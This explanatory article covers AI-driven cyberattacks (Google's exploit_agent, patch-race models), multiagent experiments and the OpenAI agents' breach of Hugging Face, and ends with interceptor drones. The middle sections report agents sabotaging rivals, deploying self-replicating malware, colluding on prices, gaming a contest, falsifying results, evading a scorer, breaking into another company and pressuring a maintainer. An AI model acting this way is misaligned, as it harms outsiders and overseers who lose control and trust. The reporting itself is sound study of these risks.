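Google describes a system called exploit_agent, which investigators found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, infers which flaw the patch repaired, writes an attack and launches it at sites that have not updated. Google's researchers said this was the first time they had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September the same researchers had still seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use.

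The server also held data stolen from victims and a set of ordinary scripts. One planted webshells, hidden back doors that let an intruder return to a website later. Another removed the webshells of other attackers. In 2016, Mirai similarly shut down competing malware on the devices it captured. A compromised machine is worth more to an intruder who doesn't have to share it, so attackers remove some of the malware that defenders would otherwise have to remove themselves.

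One exposed server is thin evidence for a general change. A comment in a configuration file described the system as a pilot, and the stolen data was stored alongside password-guessing scripts that could also have produced it. Google also sells defences against such attacks, and its short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, moves from the finding to a product called Google AI Threat Defense within a few lines. However, Google's incident-response arm, Mandiant, was less alarmed in its March 2026 report, which declined to call 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* points out.

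### What the counts of exploited flaws show

Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. An n-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has published a patch that some users have not installed. According to Help Net Security's account of the November report, the number of exploited zero-days rose to 22 in August 2026, from an average of 8 a month in 2025.

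The August jump looks less dramatic beside the rest of the year. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives an average of 11 a month for January to August, or about 88 in total. Without August, the total is about 66 over seven months, or 9.4 a month, barely above the 2025 figure. Google's researchers cautioned that a single campaign, or the timing of software makers' announcements, can easily change the monthly counts.

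The trend is clearer for known flaws, or n-days. Attackers exploited 127 flaws of all kinds in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in 2026, an increase from fewer than 3 a month to between 6 and 7. These figures are rough because the averages are rounded, but they agree with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which attributes most of the growth to attackers quickly developing exploits for patched flaws. The paper suggests, only as a possibility, that AI tools for reading patches had made this easier.

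In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, identified a zero-day it believed was built with AI. The attacker had meant to use it on a wide scale. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small rise overall. The models may be good at using known flaws but not yet good enough to find many important new ones, or states and brokers may be finding plenty and keeping them quiet. He thought the second less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws.

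### The patch race

An attacker who works from a published patch is racing the people who have to install it. In the simplest model, a system's exposure is the time its owner takes to patch minus the time attackers take to produce a working exploit, both counted from the day the patch comes out. If the owner patches first, the exposure is zero.

A company that installs patches after 20 days would have been safe from Blaster, which arrived 26 days after Microsoft's patch. Attackers in 2026 are much quicker. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group exploited within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. If an exploit arrives after four days, the same company is exposed for 16 days. The table adds a faster and a slower company, and a hypothetical future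 in which exploits take one day.

| Owner patches after | Exploit after 26 days | Exploit after 4 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 2 days |
| 20 days | 0 | 16 days | 19 days |
| 60 days | 34 days | 56 days | 59 days |

Cutting the time to exploit from four days to one makes little difference to the slowest company, which was already exposed for eight weeks. It matters most to the company that patches in three days, which used to patch before every attack and now sometimes patches too late. As attackers get faster still, careful owners therefore lose protection they had. A zero-day is exploited before the patch is released, so its time to exploit is negative. If attackers start ten days before the patch, the company that patches in 20 days is exposed for 30 days.

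Owners delay patching because patches sometimes break things and installing them interrupts service, which is why computers in the Cyber Grand Challenge lost a round's points for each patch. Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who has already planted a webshell. For this reason, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching flaws in Citrix equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

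The model also leaves out the number of attackers. Suppose attacks on a given company arrive at random, at an average rate of one per hundred days of exposure. Sixteen days of exposure then carry about a 15% chance of a break-in. If exploits take one day instead of four, exposure rises to 19 days and the chance to about 17%. But if automation lets attackers try ten times as many targets, so that attacks arrive every ten days on average, the chance over sixteen days is about 80%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the scale of an attack can matter more than its speed. In one campaign that Mandiant investigated, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to steal thousands of login details. Planning, building and running the attack took less than six hours.

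### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for software flaws, but the balance between them may shift even if it helps both equally. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often favours attackers at first and defenders later. In a land war, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps along a long border, so if both armies grow, the invader has more troops to send through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

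In a simplified model for software, a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*, which rises as they spend more. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9, because the defender then also finds 90% of the flaws the attacker finds. An equal increase in spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker when *p* is below 0.5 and the defender when it is above 0.5.

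Even when both sides find more than half the flaws, the defender isn't safe, because an attacker may need only one that the defender missed. For the expected number of such flaws to fall below one, both sides have to find about 99% of all flaws. Real searches are also not independent. An attacker and a defender who use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first, as software makers can by checking their code before release. Similarity makes many systems fail together, but here it also lets a defender predict what an attacker will find.

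deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects much the same sequence without the mathematics. He heads Google's security products business, and he predicts that AI checks will eventually become part of writing software, making code harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition in which attackers use the same models on programs that nobody has yet repaired.

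Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the patch, and announcing it publicly shows attackers where to look. Hacktron, an AI research agent on the defenders' side, discovered the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers were using it within four days. Google's researchers identified several such cases but treated them as an early sign rather than an established trend. If defensive agents find flaws faster than owners can fix them, the disclosures give attackers more flaws to exploit. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

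There is a strong case that attackers have the advantage, because they choose the target and the time, need only one opening, and can aim at whoever is slowest to update. Much of the world's equipment has no one maintaining it, as the Mirai botnet showed. The cost of good AI models and computing power has held criminals back, but they can steal access to both, so one victim may pay for the attacks on the next. Help Net Security reports that intruders in several 2026 cases ran up more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's AI accounts.

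Attackers can also waste defenders' time with failed attacks, which take almost no effort to make but which defenders still have to investigate. After patches for two flaws in the web programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work, apparently written by AI, appeared online, and security staff had to check each one.

Defenders can reply that attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, about one in 431, so an owner who can tell which flaws matter can manage the job. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, quotes Jack Cable, co-founder of the security firm Corridor, who studied AI test agents that had strayed into other people's systems. He found that they largely exploited kinds of weakness that defenders have known how to prevent for decades. Changing leaked passwords, closing unused services and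 patching known flaws work as well against an agent as against a person. The agents are also noisy, which helps defenders for now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects stealth to improve, and expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report.

Defenders' best advantage is that some of them control widely used software. When a cloud provider finds a flaw in its own service, it can repair the running system before outsiders know about it, and its customers don't have to do anything. In the patch-race model, the time to patch is then zero or less, so a published patch creates no exposure, however fast attackers become. Attackers have no comparable way to make a whole class of targets vulnerable at once, unless they break into the provider.

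Using autonomous agents for defence is harder. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) describe defensive agents that remember past events, choose what to investigate next and start to contain an intruder almost immediately. They warn that the planning, memory and tool use that make these agents useful also give them weaknesses that older security software lacked. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that attackers can turn defensive agents against the people who use them. Attackers are already interested in the software that runs agents. About half of the more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026 were in programs for coordinating agents, though Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful.

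The balance can therefore favour defenders of some software and attackers of other software, depending on who maintains it. A large cloud provider can search its own code with the best models, fix what it finds and update everyone overnight, which places it near the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. The owner of a small website or a ten-year-old router has none of these advantages, and every published patch that the owner fails to install makes the attacker's job easier. The victims of exploit_agent seem to have been more like these small owners. Its operator targeted websites in French media, entertainment and education, and the system needed only to find the ones that lacked recent patches.

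## What do AI agents do to each other, and to outsiders, when nobody planned a fight?

The operator of exploit_agent set out to break into websites, but in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents attacked one another after researchers gave them an ordinary programming job. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran the backend of a service, the part that users never see. The researchers told the agents to convert this backend from Python, each to a different programming language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* lists the languages as Rust, Go and TypeScript.

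Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen among agents in real use. Each instruction was harmless, but the service needed only one backend, so at most one agent could succeed. No agent knew about the others at first. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

### Sabotage and truces

An agent that installs its version and later finds it gone cannot easily tell whether another agent sabotaged it or was following different orders. With every model that Anthropic tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They used increasingly aggressive methods to wreck the others' work and protect their own. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and planted malicious code, some of it self-replicating, that seemed to come from another agent. As with the booksellers'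 prices, each agent's correction prompted the next, but these agents could also devise new tactics.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, for example by cancelling their access rights. It ended by passivity when all but one agent gave up, and in a truce when they all agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled.

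| Model | How the 120 episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in a mixture of ways |
| Mythos 5 | By truce in 98% of cases, or about 118 episodes |

In many truces, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile neighbours. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 instance, which had disguised a background program (a daemon), admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon".

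The 98% figure is the share of Mythos 5's episodes that ended in a truce, not the share without a fight. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Since only 2% of Mythos 5's episodes ended any other way, nearly all of its lockouts must have ended in truces. A company whose service failed during the lockout would still have lost that time.

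Newer models settled more of their fights, but greater capability did not reliably mean less force. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before looking for a solution. A model that is better at carrying out plans can also take forceful action sooner, even when it understands the conflict. One Mythos Preview instance noted that it could cancel the others' access and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless contest that would leave the service unusable.

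Anthropic suspects that to reach a peaceful outcome, a model must consider what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It must also recognise when to stop and consult a person, though developers want agents that can get past obstacles without help. Hammond and colleagues expected conflict to persist or worsen as agents became more capable. Mythos 5's truces do not fit that expectation, although the lockouts do.

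Some truces lead agents to abandon their users' instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed, without any person's approval, to hold a performance contest between their versions and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents gave up gracefully instead of following their users' instructions.

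### Queues and prices

Anthropic's other tests involved no sabotage, but several went badly because the agents were alike. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice even with a huge range of options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their working copy of the code the same name. When researchers asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either ray tracers (programs that draw scenes by simulating light) or compilers that can translate their own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

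This does more harm when the agents share something scarce. In another test, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

Each agent's choice made sense on its own. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of the places. An agent that starts sending 30 requests a second makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. Once all ten do the same, each gets a tenth again, and the system has to handle 30 times the original traffic.

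Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. Communication can also help agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. In the textbook version, sellers undercut each other until the price barely exceeds the cost. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

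When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers. A public list can be enough because it lets rivals respond quickly to a price cut, which leaves each seller little reason to cut first. Suppose three sellers with a cost of 10 each charge 14 and share 30 buyers, so that each earns 40 a round. If one cuts its price to 13, it takes all the buyers and earns 90. If the others match the cut in the next round, everyone earns 30 from then on, and after five such rounds the first seller has lost the extra 50 it gained.

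Similar agents do not always collude. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. The agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their similarity seems to have ruined cooperation in this game, although it seems to have helped them collude at customers' expense.

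### Searching and building together

Anthropic also compared two ways of searching for software flaws. In one, 45 agents shared a forum and had the same instruction to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. In the other, agents worked independently, and each searched a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

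With Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure a model's work. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated agents therefore found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3.2, but the independent agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the same number of tokens. The coordinated agents had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this approach will eventually outperform searching without coordination.

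The coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens as the independent agents but found only 12 (57%) of the 21 flaws that the independent agents had found. If the two searches were statistically independent, the coordinated agents' 133 or so flaws in the core code would also be about 57% of all the flaws there, which implies roughly 230 in total. Searches with the same model probably miss some of the same flaws, so the true number is likely to be higher. A defender who searched first with the attacker's model would therefore close many openings but leave many others.

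Agents do worse when they depend on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

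### Whom to believe

Agents that work together also have to decide which reports to trust. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could work out which scout was lying. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

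In another test, trusting the majority led agents to the wrong answer. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts only individual members knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had guessed, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

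Making agents more suspicious in general would protect them from lies, but it would also make them more likely to ignore the one agent with better information. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI faced an apparent consensus about whether to break into another company's computers.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous agent system and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

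Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the three researchers found during six days at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

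OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and tried to keep them off the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flag couldn't be retrieved through the specified flaw. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a server that the agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and replied. One agent's reasoning included the words "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

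By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

On 10 July, an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day the agents broke into the systems that serve Hugging Face's customers. They ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of running their first commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI called this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

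Much of the attack ended by accident early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to act earlier. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes on the same software server since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which wiped the messages, but incident-response leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had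 a new board the next day.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents broke into another company to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flag alone would have earned a perfect score.

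The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Their account is more convincing because they traced messages on the board back to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The motive would matter for predicting what such agents will do next, but Hugging Face had to deal with stolen credentials and compromised servers in either case.

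Tasks that no model had ever solved drove much of the behaviour. They made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. Some agents had been rewarded in training for getting round the limits of their environment, and the behaviour had become more common as training went on. OpenAI believes that training with an official teamwork tool had also taught the agents to look for collaborators when the tool was absent.

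Wijk and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their evidence. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information, though they reported that it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. They had records from about 1,300 agents, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the records contained results that agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests.

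### Why so many joined

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They took part because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson cites an example from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, in which an agent justified continuing with the words "peers doing it".

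The board also gave some agents influence over others. One with an unusually large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It told some agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would benefit everyone else. One recruiter's message ended "please honor commit". The recruiter had also pointed out that the other agent had no chance of a good score anyway. That agent's task was impossible, so it had little to lose, and the exchange is weaker evidence of loyalty than the message suggests.

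The agents developed rules for working together, such as announcing a plan and letting others veto it, but the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and triggered an action that nobody wanted, after which some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. The rules helped prevent mistakes in carrying out the group's plans, but they did nothing to stop the attack. At least one agent declined to join because it judged the activity malicious. Anderson knew of none that tried to report the others or stop them.

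### Live tests and a shared laboratory

According to Anderson, AISI announced on 4 August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also attempted a supply-chain attack during a test. Such attacks reach victims through software they already trust. The agents pressured an outsider, the maintainer of a real open-source project, to accept malicious code. Instances in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts other instances had created.

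Mythos 5 ended 98% of its fights with copies of itself in a truce. The two results don't contradict each other, because an agent can be good at making peace with its peers and still harm an outsider. A truce may even make that harm easier, since the agents no longer obstruct one another.

*Agents of Chaos* studied more everyday agents. Six of them ran for two weeks in February 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to services such as email and chat and lets it run commands. Each had an owner and its own virtual machine. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

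In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent named Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she confirmed the request, it reset its email account and lost access to its mail. The paper also describes an agent that kept answering the same emails because its instructions included no rule for stopping. Its eleven case studies include failures between agents, such as unsafe practices that spread from one to another and defamatory claims that agents passed on.

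The researchers set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. People prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to act alone. OpenAI's agents behaved very differently five months later, but they ran on other models, had a score to pursue and could work for days, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the models.

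### Can a group be less safe than its members?

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the group made its members' failures worse in the OpenAI incident. Mathematical examples show that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but whether that happened here depends on what the agents would have done alone. Anderson argues that the board made them more able and more willing to attack.

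There is fairly good evidence that agents can do more together than alone. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer treats that answer, but it can arrange for other agents to get that information. During the attack, agents quickly reproduced and extended each other's discoveries.

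There is also evidence against the importance of coordination. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to a single instance of its research model. In May, an agent in training had already used an exposed Hugging Face login to search for a file, apparently without help. In Anthropic's search for flaws within the same code, coordination gave no clear advantage per token. Anderson replies that a real attack benefits more from coordination, because many agents can act before defenders respond and can combine separate findings. That is plausible because a break-in, unlike a search for flaws, is a chain of steps.

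It is harder to show that the group made its members more willing. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of the total, and they were not a random sample. The 90% participation rate therefore shows how agents that were already breaking the rules responded to an invitation. To measure the effect of peers, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks, with and without the board, and compare how many attacked outsiders.

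The setting also limits what the incident can show about agents in ordinary use. During the tests, OpenAI had switched off the systems that block dangerous requests and did not use the system that reviews risky actions in its products. Anderson describes this as deliberately disabling monitoring, but OpenAI's general security monitoring still worked and raised alerts in June and July. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold. That result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had been enough to find the logins.

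Almost all of this evidence concerns copies of one model, or models from one company. *Agents of Chaos* used two models, but agents on the same chat server ran on the same model. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to behave less alike, though still more alike than people. OpenAI's agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were nearly identical, so mixed groups might find it harder to organise an attack. They might also find it harder to agree on a truce.

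Anderson also claims, more speculatively, that rogue groups will tend to become more ambitious, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so have more reason to form groups, and because attempts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent ones. The evidence from the OpenAI incident is mixed. The group kept to its modest aim of passing a test, even when it had access to another company's servers. But the board came back after OpenAI wiped it, rebuilt by agents that had trained while an earlier version existed.

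He also warns that training against one failure can cause another. Agents that learn to work as helpers under a coordinator may defer too readily to a group, and those that learn to resist manipulation may become aggressive. After Anthropic introduced training to resist manipulation, along with training for business tasks, Claude agents in a simulated vending-machine business lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

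## How do drones fight drones?

Interceptor drones ram other drones or explode beside them. Their main targets are Russia's Shahed drones. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). A typical one costs a few thousand dollars, although in 2018 Brundage and colleagues thought that drones built only to catch other drones might be prohibitively expensive.

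The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed attack drone that flies to coordinates its operators enter beforehand and explodes when it gets there. Russia makes its own version, the Geran-2. It has a piston engine, flies at about 185 km/h and carries 50 to 90 kg of explosives, according to *Counter-UAS industry briefing (2)* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026). The basic model follows a fixed route and makes almost no decisions in flight, and in the first drone fights against it, a person steered the opposing drone by radio. Both sides have since added software and countermeasures.

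### An interception from start to finish

A radar team usually detects a Shahed drone first. Ground microphones also pick up the sound of its engine, and battle-management software combines the reports into one picture of the sky. Air-defence crews then receive a cue, which tells them where to look. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a commander following red markers on a tablet, where a circle shows the airspace his unit must protect. Ukraine also uses jamming and AI to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors have a better chance of catching them.

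The crew launches its drone and the pilot flies it towards the position on the screen. Whether it can catch the target depends on speed and timing. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that the Sting, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor, could exceed 300 km/h and operate out to about 25 km. If a Shahed is 5 km ahead and flying away, a Sting gains on it at 115 km/h and catches it in under three minutes, after flying 13 km. If the crew launches three minutes later, the Shahed is 14 km ahead, and the Sting would have to fly 37 km to catch it, which is beyond its range. Phoenix, who commands drone operations for the National Guard unit Lazar's Group, told the paper that his crews needed better radar most.

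Radar can bring the interceptor to the right area but cannot aim it. The pilot has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, approach from behind, and ram it or set off a charge nearby, which usually knocks off a wing or the engine (Moskalenko, 2026, *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*). Fog, low cloud and rain make the target hard to see, and strong wind makes the interceptor hard to control.

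In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that a more automated interceptor had shot down a Shahed over Kharkiv region. The table compares the interceptor with ordinary practice earlier in the year.

| Step | Most crews | The June trial |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors find the target and a radar team watches the screen | Sensors find the target |
| Cueing | Software merges the data and the crew sees where to go | The operator selects the target with one click |
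| Launch | The crew launches the drone | The drone sets off after the click |
| Pursuit | A pilot flies it by radio | Software flies it |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot finds the target on camera and steers | Software recognises the target and steers |
| Impact | The pilot rams the target or sets off the charge | Software completes the attack |

Fedorov said that the interceptor automated 95% of the process between launch and destruction, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). It is unclear what the percentage measures. The operator's click takes a second, but it includes choosing the target, the step where a mistake would do the most harm.

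Other systems divide the work differently. El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the Zirka, on which a cheap hobbyist computer runs a vision program that can spot a Shahed up to a kilometre away. The operator confirms the target, the software follows it, and the pilot adjusts the closing speed. In the spring, Phoenix said his pilots mostly flew by hand because AI features sometimes "just aren't working". One successful trial in June doesn't show that most crews have since changed their methods.

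### Jamming, cables and onboard software

A pilot who steers an interceptor by radio sends it commands and receives its video. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Russia has begun to mount jammers on its attack drones. This works well because the interceptor has to come close, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance.

Suppose the pilot's transmitter is 100 times as powerful as the Shahed's jammer and 10 km from the interceptor. When the interceptor is 1 km from the Shahed, both signals reach it with equal strength. Closer than that, the jammer's signal is stronger, so the pilot may lose control in the last kilometre, where steering matters most. Radios can often work through some noise, so the distance varies, but the jammer's signal always gets stronger relative to the pilot's as the interceptor approaches.

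Crews protect their interceptors from jamming in several ways. Lazar's Group builds its own control and video transmitters to resist it. Some interceptors, including versions of Ukraine's P1-Sun, unwind a thin glass fibre that carries the commands and the video, which leaves no radio link to jam. However, the drone has to carry the whole reel, and a long chase needs a lot of fibre. Onboard software can also help. If a program like the Zirka's can take control a kilometre from the target, the drone can still complete its attack if it loses the pilot's signal after that.

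Russia's Shahed drones navigate partly by satellite, and Ukraine jams the signals. According to a study by the Institute for Science and International Security that Butterworth-Hayes cites, Russia responded with 16-element antennas that cope better with jamming. It also added cameras and modems that let distant operators change a drone's route or make it dodge. The modems give Ukraine another radio link to attack, so Russia too has a reason to move decisions on board. Many fast Ukrainian interceptors also depend on a radio link, to an American satellite service that worked only with restrictions for ten days in October 2026.

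Interceptors guided by onboard software are still vulnerable to countermeasures. Russia has fitted attack drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the interceptor's camera, which makes it useless to both a vision program and a pilot. Some Russian drones carry air-to-air missiles to shoot back. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026) describes drones that fire nets at their pursuers.

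Russia's Yolka interceptor seems to rely more on software than most Ukrainian ones do. A soldier launches it by hand at an approaching drone. The Yolka weighs less than 1.5 kg, flies at up to 230 km/h and destroys its target mainly by ramming it. Soha's *Nga công bố video UAV trang bị trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports the Russian defence ministry's claim that the software identifies the target, calculates the distance and plots the course. Automation is easier here because the soldier has already found the target and the flight is short.

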